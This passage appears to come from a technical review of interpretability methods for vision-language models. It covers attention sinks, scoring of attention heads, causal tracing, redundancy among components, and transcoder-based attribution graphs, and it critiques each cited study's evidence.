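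Here i is the position of the word, j is the image token, and W is the matrix that maps a head's output back to the width of the residual stream. In LLaVA, the largest contributions came from about the last 36 of the 576 image tokens, in the first attention layer. These tokens cover the bottom row and a half of the 24 by 24 grid. The pattern was the same in all three sets of questions.

Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens may summarise the image information relevant to the question, but LLaVA's design makes this unlikely. The image tokens can never attend to the question. They also reach the first attention layer straight from the connector, before they have exchanged any information inside the language model, so any summary would have to come from CLIP, which never receives the question. The last image tokens are also the closest to the text, so their position alone may explain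 part of the effect.

Neo and colleagues' knockout of the last row is inconclusive because text positions could still attend to that row. Replacing the last 36 tokens with average tokens would be a more direct test.

Basu and colleagues also used activation patching to find which layers matter at the word's position. They replaced "this building" with a phrase such as "Taj Mahal" and restored layer outputs from the original run. The first four MLP layers had the largest effects in LLaVA, while layers 4 to 7 had the largest effects in its language model alone. But only the words differed between the two runs, so restoring an early layer's output may bring back the original wording as well as information from the image.

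### Why attention is not information

Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a large share of attention whatever the question is. A sink need not carry much information, because a head multiplies each position's value vector by its attention weight, and a sink's value vector can be short. For example, a head might put a weight of 0.4 on a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.05 on a token over the bus whose value vector has length 2. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.04 and the bus token one of length 0.10, although the sink received eight times as much attention. Even a long value vector would carry no information about the picture if it were the same for every picture.

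Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured how much sink tokens contribute in newer models. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly across the image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, sinks held 29 to 77% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3 to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length.

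The keys of these sink tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text token that attracts the most attention. When the researchers gave that text token's key to eight random image tokens, those eight took 91 to 97% of the attention on the image. When they removed the shared direction from the sinks' keys, most of the freed attention went to the text token, and accuracy changed by at most three points. A token's key therefore determines how much attention it attracts, separately from the value it passes on.

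The edit greatly changed attention maps, which many researchers use to see which parts of an image a model attends to. Before the edit, the most-attended image token never lay on the object in question. Afterwards, it did in 16 to 72% of the pictures, depending on the model.

Gemma 4 is an exception. As in Gemma 3, most of its layers limit attention to recent tokens, so they often can't attend to the text sink. Image tokens then serve as sinks instead, but their value vectors have ordinary lengths and the model uses them. Applying the same edit to the 12-billion-parameter version changed its output probabilities more than 100 times as much as it did in the four models above.

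### Do sinks summarise the picture?

Some sinks originate in the vision encoder. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, three to five of the encoder's vectors per image have a length above 100, while most are below 60. In the language model, each of these tokens received 1.13% of the attention, about seven times as much as an ordinary image token. Other image tokens become sinks only inside the language model, and the unusually large entries in their residual streams are not the same ones as in sinks from the encoder.

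Luo and colleagues tested what the encoder's sinks contain by training two sets of linear classifiers on CLIP's vectors. One set used the average of an image's sinks, and the other used the average of five random ordinary tokens.

| What the classifier had to predict | Chance | Ordinary tokens | Sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the object | 10% | 51.2% | 86.5% |
| Brightness of the picture | 25% | 36.1% | 65.3% |
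| Number of objects | 25% | 44.7% | 55.5% |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25% | 29.5% | 31.0% |

The sinks contain much more information about the main object and the lighting than five random tokens do, but hardly any more about where the object is. The random tokens may all miss the object, so this comparison somewhat favours the sinks.

Luo and colleagues then ran the model on 600 image-question pairs with either only the sinks or only the other image tokens. With only the sinks, the model did well on questions about a simple picture as a whole. Removing the sinks improved its performance on questions about details in complex pictures. Moving the sinks to the front of the image sequence, where all later image tokens can attend to them, raised scores on MathVista, a benchmark of visual maths problems, by 0.4 to 1.8 points in four models.

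Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that their models hardly use sinks, which seems to conflict with these results. However, the two groups studied different tokens, since one selected them by vector length in the encoder and the other by attention in the language model. Zhang, Martin and colleagues also measured accuracy on small details in large pictures, where Luo and colleagues would expect sinks to help little. Neo and colleagues chose small objects too, so their finding that replacing such tokens barely affects naming is consistent with this expectation. Whether the newer models use their sinks for questions about a whole scene remains to be tested.

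### Scoring attention heads

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph in one word. They used 200 photographs whose main object the models named correctly.

To switch off a head, they replaced its keys and values at the image positions with averages from 100 photographs. The head could still attend to those positions, but they no longer held anything specific to the current picture. Unlike a knockout, this leaves the image positions with a fairly normal share of attention, so it should amplify the other positions much less.

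Switching off one head at a time had little effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the score of the correct word in 80% of cases. Kim and colleagues therefore switched off a random 75% of the heads, recorded the score, and repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted score = b + sum over heads of θ(head) · x(head)

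For each head, x is 1 if the head is on and 0 if it is off, and θ is the head's estimated contribution. The score is scaled to be 1 with all heads on and 0 with all heads off. Since 768 of the 1,024 heads are off in each run, a head's possible backups are usually off too, which makes its contribution easier to detect. The linear model explained 82% of the variation in new runs of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and between 77% and 92% across the ten models.

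A small group of heads is enough for the model to name the object, but the model can often name it without that group. Kim and colleagues first started with all heads off and turned them on in order of θ until the score passed 0.8. They then started with all heads on and turned them off in the same order until the score fell below 0.2. The second test required turning off many more heads than the first had turned on, and the gap grew with model size.

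The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little, which agrees with Palacios and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5 can skip the first few layers for image tokens. In all ten models, a head's attention to the image did not predict its contribution.

### Do the same heads serve different images?

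Some heads contributed for nearly every photograph, others only for certain objects. Similar heads contributed for photographs of the same object, even when the object's size and position varied, and for photographs of related objects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 22 in layer 15 was among the five most important heads for both a dog and a doughnut. The logit lens decoded its output to words such as "dog" and "fetch" for the dog, and "Baker" and "bread" for the doughnut.

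The pattern also held when Kim and colleagues changed the wording of the request or the style of the picture. For nine rewordings, the heads' contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.97 with those for the original wording, where 1 means identical proportions. Sketches and clip art gave similar patterns to photographs. All these tests asked for the name of an object, so they do not show whether the same heads handle counting or spatial relations.

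Kim and colleagues also tested which text positions the important heads write to. Almost all the image information went to the marker "ASSISTANT:", which opens the model's turn and ends with the answer position. The words of the question received no significant amount. LLaVA-1.5-7B splits the marker into five tokens, and when only three of them could receive image information, the score stayed at 97.7% of its previous level.

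Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that question tokens take in image information in the lower and middle layers. But half of their question types listed possible answers, while Kim and colleagues' prompt listed none. Kim and colleagues also turned off all but the most important heads, which may have removed a second route through the question tokens. Their result supports the suggestion that the markers can carry image information.

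Kim and colleagues applied the same regression to image tokens in the LLaVA models, switching off 75% of the tokens at random. Only some of the tokens over the object contributed, along with a few in the background. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these contributions had a correlation of 0.70 with attention weighted by the importance of each head and text position. Raw attention maps lack this weighting, so the result does not show that they are a good guide to which tokens contribute.

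### Attention and MLP layers

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, compared whole attention and MLP layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They asked the models whether an object was present in each of 500 photographs, added noise to the photograph, and then restored one layer's output at one group of positions. Their recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that this restoration brings back, calculated like Salazar and colleagues' restoration score.

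Attention layers mattered most in the middle of the network, at the last position. Attention from the last position to the object's image tokens and to the word for the object rose sharply around layer 15 of 32. This is close to layer 16, which Wang and colleagues, using edited images, found most influential in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

For MLP layers, the most important positions were the object's image tokens in early layers, the question's word for the object in middle layers, and the last position in late layers. The question names the object, which may explain why a word in the prompt matters here but not in Kim and colleagues' open prompt.

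Li and colleagues asked only about objects that were present, so the correct answer was always "yes". A component that makes "yes" more likely for any picture would therefore also get a high recovery rate. Adding questions about absent objects would distinguish such a component from one that carries information about the object.

### When the effects do not add up

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, included questions about absent objects. They used 1,000 questions per model from the hardest version of POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. In this version, the absent objects often appear with the pictured ones in other pictures. They added noise with three times the normal spread to the image tokens, which reduced accuracy to about 50%, and then restored one attention or MLP layer at a time.

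In each of five models, they selected 26 to 48 components whose effects differed clearly between questions the model answered correctly and questions on which it reported an absent object. "Grounding" components had a larger effect when the answer was correct, and "hallucination" components had a larger effect when it was wrong. The selection excludes components that matter equally in both cases, so it doesn't cover every component that carries image information.

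The researchers then restored all the components in a group together and compared the result with their separate effects:

ratio = |joint effect| / sum of |single effects|

A ratio of 1 means that the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects. Across the five models, both groups of components, and both correct and wrong answers, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 and averaged 0.32. At the average ratio, ten components with single effects of 0.1 each would have a joint effect of about 0.32 instead of 1. Liu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that the components are strongly redundant.

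Part of this shortfall may instead arise because the denominator ignores signs, so effects in opposite directions lower the ratio even when they add up exactly. If 70% of the effects are positive, 30% are negative and all are the same size, the ratio is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The table applies this calculation to the grounding components on correctly answered questions.

| Model | Components tested | Selected | Positive grounding effects | Ratio with cancellation alone | Measured ratio |
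|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 26 | 83% | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64 | 48 | 68% | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 80 | 31 | 61% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 27 | 74% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 45 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.19 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-14B, cancellation explains only part of the shortfall, so the effects probably overlap. In the LLaVA and Llama models, cancellation could explain the whole shortfall. The calculation is rough because real effects differ in size. If the positive effects are larger than the negative ones, overlap explains more of the shortfall than this calculation suggests.

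### The risk of cutting weak components

Two components may have overlapping effects because they hold copies of the same information or because one passes it to the other. These two cases have opposite consequences for anyone who wants to remove components. The table shows both cases and a third, in which the model needs both components. A value of 1 is the full effect on the answer, and A and B behave alike.

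| Arrangement | Restore one in a noisy run | Remove one from a normal run | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: either A or B is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain: A passes information to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Combination: the answer needs A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For both copies and chains, the effects of restoring each component separately add up to 2, while restoring them together has an effect of 1. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum is 0.5 in both cases, so the ratio alone is not enough to tell whether a component has a backup.

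When two components carry the same information, removing either one alone has no effect because the other remains. Both therefore score 0, and a researcher who cuts low-scoring components loses the information. Ranking components by restoring them one at a time keeps both copies but misses components that work only in combination. In either case, the individual scores do not predict what the remaining components can do together. A set that accounts for 80% of the summed effects may restore much more or much less than 80% of the answer's score.

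Liu, Zhong and colleagues ranked 30 hallucination components in LLaVA-1.6-7B by how strongly their effects differed between correct and wrong answers, then halved the outputs of the highest-ranked ones. Accuracy was 88.5% normally, 88.8% with the top 15 halved, and 79.5% with all 30 halved. The 15 lower-ranked components, which a simple cutoff would discard, therefore mattered a good deal for accuracy.

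Small changes to a component's output can also fail to reveal its importance. On a set of 100 questions, halving the outputs of all the grounding components changed accuracy by at most two points in any of the five models. Setting those outputs to zero reduced accuracy to 50 or 51%, the level expected from guessing.

### What a graph can group or leave out

For questions about one object, a graph can combine the object's image tokens and their immediate neighbours into one node, since Neo and colleagues found most of the object's information there. A second node can hold the rest of the image, and leaving it out is risky because Kim and colleagues found that some background tokens contribute. If the question is about the whole scene, the encoder's sinks should have their own node.

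Sinks that mainly attract attention can share a node. For questions about details, they can probably be left out in the four full-attention models that Zhang, Martin and colleagues edited, but Gemma 4's sinks need to stay. Editing a sink's key or replacing its content with an average is a safer way to test whether it matters than deleting the token, because deletion would amplify the other positions.

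On the text side, the markers before the answer need their own node, separate from the question. A graph without these markers would have missed most of the transfer in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Heads that contribute to the same kinds of object can form one node in the graph, as long as the researcher tests them as a group. Kim and colleagues' two counts suggest two tests. The first keeps only the chosen heads on and checks whether the model still gives the answer. The second turns off only those heads and checks whether the model stops giving it. If the model gives the answer in both tests, the graph describes one sufficient route but omits at least one backup. Scoring the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B takes about 0.81 hours per photograph on one graphics processor, or roughly 160 hours for 200 photographs.

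A group that passes both tests for naming objects may not pass them for another task. In *FG-TRACER*, Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between whole groups of tokens in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the models had to read text in a picture, the image influenced the reply directly. When they reasoned step by step about a chart, the image contributed throughout the reasoning, but the final answer came mainly from the words the model had already written. A graph for chart questions therefore needs nodes for those generated words, which a graph built from one-word answers would not contain.

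## What does a causal graph that starts at the projected image tokens show?

A causal graph that starts at the projected image tokens can show how features inside the language model connect those tokens to a word in the answer, but not how the vision encoder produced the tokens. In its usual form, it also leaves out why a text position attends to one image token rather than another.

Knockout and patching experiments usually work with whole vectors, heads or layers. The vector at the word "bus" may hold a colour, a location and much else, and a patch moves all of it together. An attribution graph divides these vectors into smaller parts called features and calculates how much each feature contributes to later ones for one input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method for text-only models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Yang, Xiong and colleagues extended it to Gemma-3-4B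 in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026).

### Replacing the MLP layers

The individual units inside an MLP layer, its neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder replaces the layer with a much wider one in which only a few units, the features, are active at a time. For an MLP input x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc), keeping only the k largest entries

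TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output when active. Training adjusts both vectors until TC(x) is close to the output of the real MLP layer, without changing the language model.

Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B's language model. Each transcoder has 163,840 features, 64 for each of the residual stream's 2,560 dimensions, and at most 48 are active at any position. They trained the transcoders on 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned photographs from ImageNet, and 72,000 images with questions and answers from the Cauldron dataset.

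In every layer, transcoders trained on this mixture explained more of the variance in the MLP output than transcoders trained on text alone, and the gap was largest in the middle of the network. Yang and colleagues suggest that images make the model's representations easier to explain. But they tested each transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on, so the MLP outputs at image positions may simply be easier to reconstruct.

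A transcoder is never exact, so the method keeps the remainder as a separate node:

e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

Adding this error back makes the output exactly right for the input under study. The error node can contribute to later features, but it has no incoming edges and no interpretation. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the model's refusal of a disguised request for malware, because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

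### Computing an edge

The graph for one image and one question takes five steps:

1. Run the original model and store its attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Write each MLP output as the sum of its active features' contributions, a bias and the error.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their stored values.
4. Calculate an edge from every active feature, input token and error node to every later feature and to the candidate answer words.
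5. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer.

The third step makes the calculation simple. An attention head's output normally depends on an image token in two ways, through the weight on that token and through its value vector. Once the weight is fixed, only the value vector can vary, and doubling it doubles the token's contribution. Everything between two features is then linear, and the edge from a source s to a target t is

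edge(s → t) = a(s) · [ dec(s)ᵀ · J · enc(t) ]

Here a(s) is the source's activation, dec(s) is its decoder vector, and enc(t) is the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix describing how a change in the residual stream at the source alters the residual stream at the target. It adds up all the routes through residual connections and frozen attention heads, but leaves out routes through MLP layers because the features in those layers have their own edges.

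Suppose a feature for red surfaces has an activation of 4 at an image token over the bus, and one head at the word "bus" gives that token an attention weight of 0.25. The head's matrices map the feature's decoder vector to a vector whose dot product with the target's encoder vector is, say, 2. Ignoring normalisation, the edge weight is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2.

The target's pre-activation, its value before the ReLU, is the dot product of its encoder vector with the MLP input at that position. That input is a sum of everything earlier layers have added, so the dot product splits into one term for each source:

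pre-activation(t) = sum over sources s of edge(s → t)

The transcoders' biases add a constant, which this formula omits. For a "red vehicle" feature at the word "bus", the terms might be:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Image token over the bus, directly | +1.5 |
| "Red surface" feature at that token | +2.0 |
| "Colour" feature in the question | +0.8 |
| "Sky" feature at another image token | −0.6 |
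| Error nodes | +0.3 |
| Pre-activation | 4.0 |

### Where the sum ends

The "red surface" feature is itself the sum of its own incoming edges, so a researcher can expand it in the same way, and then expand its sources. This continues until only nodes without incoming edges remain: text tokens, error nodes and image tokens. For an image token with projected vector v(i), the edge is

edge(i → t) = v(i)ᵀ · J · enc(t)

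In Gemma-3-4B, the 256 image tokens contain 256 × 2,560 = 655,360 numbers, and the graph treats all of them as given. It therefore shows none of the computation in SigLIP, the pooling or the projection that produced them. Two different pictures that produced the same image tokens would have identical graphs. If the encoder had moved the colour of the bus into a neighbouring token, the graph would start from that token and wouldn't show where the colour came from.

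*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. It similarly starts the graph at the text encoder's output and does not decompose that output.

Yang and colleagues analyze the vision encoder only to make heat maps, which help them judge what a feature at an image position responds to. They take the most focused attention heads in SigLIP's last layers, average their weights within each layer and multiply the results across layers. The product estimates how strongly each image token draws on each part of the picture.

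These maps are not causal. They combine attention weights but ignore the value vectors and MLP layers, so a patch can appear bright without affecting the token. The attention sinks in the language model show how large the gap between attention and effect can be. Yang and colleagues also report that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region. An error in a heat map doesn't change the graph's edges, but it can lead a researcher to mislabel a feature.

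### What the features in Gemma 3 represent

Yang and colleagues named each feature by looking at the inputs that activated it most, taken from 28,000 images and 10,000 passages of text. For some graphs they added 20 to 100 related pictures from the internet. Thirty extra pictures of sea otters made the features in a sea otter graph much easier to interpret. But a feature for wet fur in general would look like a sea otter feature unless the set also contained other wet animals.

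In the lower layers, most features responded either to images or to text. Features that responded to both the look of a thing and its name appeared from about layer 20 of 34, or 59% of the language model's depth. There were exceptions, such as a picture of a sum whose image tokens activated features for numerals in lower layers. In knockout studies of other models, most of the transfer into text positions happens earlier, at 25 to 50% of depth. The findings are compatible because information can move to a text position before the model combines it with the meaning of a word.

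The sea otter graph contains several kinds of association:

- a feature for sea lions, which look similar;
- a feature for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs;
- a feature for the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live.

When the model was given a picture of Mars, its features for planets activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither. Yang and colleagues conclude that the language model has a partly separate space for visual similarity, which merges with word meanings only in the upper layers.

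Yang and colleagues arranged these features into readable circuits by hand, with features judged to have similar functions combined into one node. The edge between two nodes is the sum of the edges between their features, so opposite effects can cancel. If one "planet" feature contributes +3 to the answer and another −3, the combined edge is zero, although changing either feature would affect the answer. Grouping by hand also makes it hard to tell how much a circuit depends on the person who drew it, and they acknowledge that the manual work hinders quantitative evaluation.

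Some of the grouping is needed because many visual features are near-duplicates. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLT-Forge* that ordinary transcoders often learn the same concept in several layers, which fills the graph with repeated nodes. A cross-layer transcoder, the type Ameisen and colleagues used, can reduce this duplication because each feature may contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

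### Changing Mars into Earth

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about what would happen if a feature changed. To test one, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on those for Earth, which they had found in a second graph. The later features and the answer changed to Earth.

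This shows that the chosen features can control the answer, but not that the model needed the Mars features, because the Earth features might have been strong enough to change the answer alone. Suppressing the Mars features without adding anything would test that. Yang and colleagues judged their interventions by inspecting individual cases and reported no success rate.

The test has another limit. They ran it on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so it supports the graph as a description of that replacement. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of text-only Qwen-3 models, the researchers instead kept the original MLP layers and added only the difference that the edited features make:

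change in MLP output = W_dec · (z_edited − z)

Running the Mars test in this way would show whether the unmodified Gemma responds as the graph predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this kind of agreement in an 18-layer text model. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the resulting changes in the replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A long path from an image token to the answer is therefore less certain than any single edge in it.

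The size of the error nodes matters too. A common measure is the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the share of the input tokens' influence on the answer that passes through no error nodes. Draye and colleagues report scores of about 0.8 for two text-only models. Yang and colleagues don't report one for Gemma, so it is unclear how much of the image's influence their features account for.

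### A sum and a sixth finger

For a picture of the sum 1 + 2, the graph contained visual features for the numeral 3, for groups of three objects, and for charts, with the heat map highlighting the axis around 3. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the addition with visual features. They also found features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, and suspect that these do the addition in a form shared with text.

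The graph does not settle which features the model uses to calculate the answer. Yang and colleagues say they find it hard to tell whether a "3" feature is a step in the calculation or only represents a result that the model has already computed elsewhere. Suppressing the visual "3" features and, in a separate run, the operation features would show which of them the answer depends on.

Another picture showed a hand with six fingers, and the model output "5". In the graph, image tokens activated visual features for a hand and features for the number five, which led directly to that answer. Yang and colleagues found no feature for six fingers or six objects, and the score for "6" was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits such as 1 and 7. The model seems to have recognised a hand and given the usual number of fingers without counting.

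The missing "six" feature has several possible explanations:

- The encoder did not represent the extra finger clearly.
- The image tokens contained it, but the language model did not use it.
- Other features suppressed a "six" feature, and the graph leaves out inactive features.
- The transcoder never learned such a feature, so the information is in an error node.

Yang and colleagues lean towards a weakness in the encoder as the explanation, but they also consider that the model may ignore the evidence. A graph that starts at the projected image tokens cannot be used to distinguish these explanations, because it has no node for the finger at any stage before the language model.

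### Do transcoders find the right parts of the picture?

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders, also on Gemma-3-4B. A sparse autoencoder has the same form as a transcoder but learns to reconstruct its own input. Here it reconstructed the MLP output, while the transcoder predicted that output from the MLP input.

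They trained both with 40,960 features per layer and allowed 64 to be active. They then scored each image patch by how much its features should affect a chosen word in a caption, such as a noun or an adjective:

score(patch) = sum over layers and features of a(i) · [ dec(i) · g ]

Here g is the gradient of the word's score with respect to the MLP output. Damianos and colleagues removed the 1, 5 or 10 patches with the highest scores. Removing the transcoder's patches lowered the word's probability more and left the model less certain than removing the sparse autoencoder's patches did. The evidence is from individual captions, without averages over the dataset.

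The formula also makes it doubtful that better features explain the difference. Adding up a(i) · dec(i) over all features gives the reconstructed MLP output minus a bias. Both methods reconstruct the same outputs, and both leave about 5% of the variance unexplained. If the researchers added the features together, the two scores for a patch should be nearly equal, and any difference would come from the biases and the reconstruction errors. A test that removes single features instead of whole patches would compare the two methods more directly.

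As a control, Damianos and colleagues paired questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with irrelevant pictures. Removing the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect, and the graphs had very few connections from the image tokens to the answer. This shows that removing a few patches does not generally disrupt the model, so the drops in the caption experiment probably came from losing relevant information. But when the answer doesn't depend on the picture, removing patches chosen by any method should be harmless, so the control is not evidence for transcoders over sparse autoencoders.

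### Predicting hallucinations from the shape of a graph

Damianos and colleagues also asked whether graphs of wrong answers look different. They used 150 of the model's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5's labels divided them into 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers. For each graph, they calculated five numbers that describe its shape and how evenly its features contribute. Three differed reliably between the groups:

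| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between connected tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Evenness of the features' contributions (entropy) | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the strongest feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

A simple classifier that used all five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, which means it ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

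The result is modest, and text length may explain part of it. The distance between tokens influenced the classifier most, and this distance can be larger just because a question or an answer is longer. A classifier that uses only the question and answer lengths would be a useful comparison. Damianos and colleagues do not claim that their method is better than detectors based on the model's output.

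They also found that only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer responded to a single word, while about half responded to 21 to 100 words. They take this as evidence that features do not correspond to single concepts. However, counting words is a strict test, because a feature for a single concept such as animals should respond to "dog", "cat" and many other words.

### Are the features part of the model?

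A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's output without dividing the computation as the layer does. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features closely match a single neuron of the original MLP layer in both their encoder and decoder vectors. In Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers.

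The other features varied more between training runs, and their response to small changes in the input did not match that of the MLP layer. This matters for attribution graphs because an edge is meant to describe how a target feature responds to a change, and a transcoder with a small reconstruction error can still get that response wrong.

A feature that links the appearance of Mars to its name may therefore come from Gemma itself or partly from the particular transcoder used. Training a second transcoder from a different random start and checking whether the same feature reappears would help distinguish these possibilities. Shabalin and Piotrowski also show that neurons can serve directly as graph nodes, although transcoders better capture specific concepts, such as two-word phrases.

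### Heads and neurons instead of features

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, built graphs from attention heads and MLP neurons in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They wanted to know why models answer questions about pictures less accurately than questions about equivalent text. Each of their five tasks has an image version and a text version. In the counting task, for example, the model receives either a picture of several objects or a list such as "car flower banana".

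They scored every head and neuron at every position with a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between two inputs, which reduces the error of the straight-line approximation. For each task, they then searched for the smallest set of components that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the correct answer when all other components took their activations from a different prompt. On average, these sets contained 15% of the components for pictures and 7% for text.

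On average, the picture and text versions of a task shared only 18% of their components, after a correction for chance. Nikankin and colleagues split the components by position and exchanged one group at a time between the two versions:

| Position | Overlap | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or its text equivalent | about 0% | No better than random components |
| The question | 12% | Nearly as good as before |
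| The last position | 38% | Nearly as good as before |

The components that process the question therefore do similar work in both versions, even though they are mostly different components. The main difference is in how the model processes the picture. The vectors of image tokens gradually become more similar to those of the equivalent text, but mostly in later layers, after text positions have taken in much of the image information.

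To test whether this delay matters, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model once, copied the image tokens' vectors from a layer in the second half of the network, and inserted them at a layer in the first half during a second run. Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with accuracy on text. The gain ranged from 0.3 points for factual questions in Qwen2-VL-7B to 17.8 points for judging the mood of a scene in Pixtral-12B.

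The second run gives the image tokens extra processing, which might by itself raise accuracy. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues repeated the procedure with text, and the gain was smaller than with images in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but accuracy on text was already higher, so it had less room to rise. They also chose the best of many layer pairs, which can inflate the gain if they used the same questions to choose the pair and to report the result.

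These graphs also start at the projected image tokens. Unlike attribution graphs, they capture a component's effect on where later heads attend, because the gradient passes through the softmax. However, they identify heads and neurons but don't show what information each one carries.

### What frozen attention leaves out

In an attribution graph, the attention weight of 0.25 from the word "bus" to an image token is treated as fixed. It determines the size of the edge between them, but the graph doesn't show what produced it. The model may have attended to that token because the query contained "bus" and the key contained the shape of a bus. The graph has no edge for that match, although without it the bus's colour might never have reached the text.

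Ameisen and colleagues found that this can make a graph useless. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as (B). The graph connected the "B" in the question to the answer "B" but left out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Multiple-choice questions about images could have the same problem, since models can mark the correct option and copy it later.

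In the shapes-and-letters task that Gandikota and colleagues studied, the answer position used the named shape's location to find the letter in the image. An attribution graph could contain the edge from the letter to the answer, but it would not show the location's role in selecting the letter, because the location acts through the attention query.

An attribution graph keeps the attention weights fixed whatever a researcher removes, so heads that would shift their attention to a second copy of the information cannot do so. Attention knockout changes those weights and lets the later layers respond, so it can reveal that the model has another route for the information. Neither method explains why the model attended to an image token.

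That difference can be large. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) changed what certain heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to. They had to alter about 3 to 10% of all heads to change the answer, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate by attending to the missing information.

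### Tracing attention back to features

Kamath and colleagues add the missing part by dividing the attention score itself. Before the softmax, the score is a product of the query and the key, and each of these comes from a residual stream that researchers can write as a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of features:

score = sum over i and j of a(i) · b(j) · [ v(i)ᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · v(j) ] + terms with biases and errors

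Here a(i) and v(i) are the activation and vector of a feature at the query position, b(j) and v(j) are those of a feature at the key position, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already divided attention scores this way in a small model that plays Othello. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so that a researcher knows which scores to examine.

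For the question about the war, they found heads that tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders so that they could track single heads, but this makes edges that pass through MLP layers nonlinear. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes an alternative from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Its graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, a text-only model, keep the transcoders and add a separate type of node for attention, with a list of the feature pairs that explain why the model attends from one position to another.

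*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead tries to simplify the attention itself by training a model to use fewer attention connections. In one example about opposites, five query-key pairs accounted for 80% of the connection from features for "large" to the answer "small". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for matching features in queries and keys without training sparse autoencoders.

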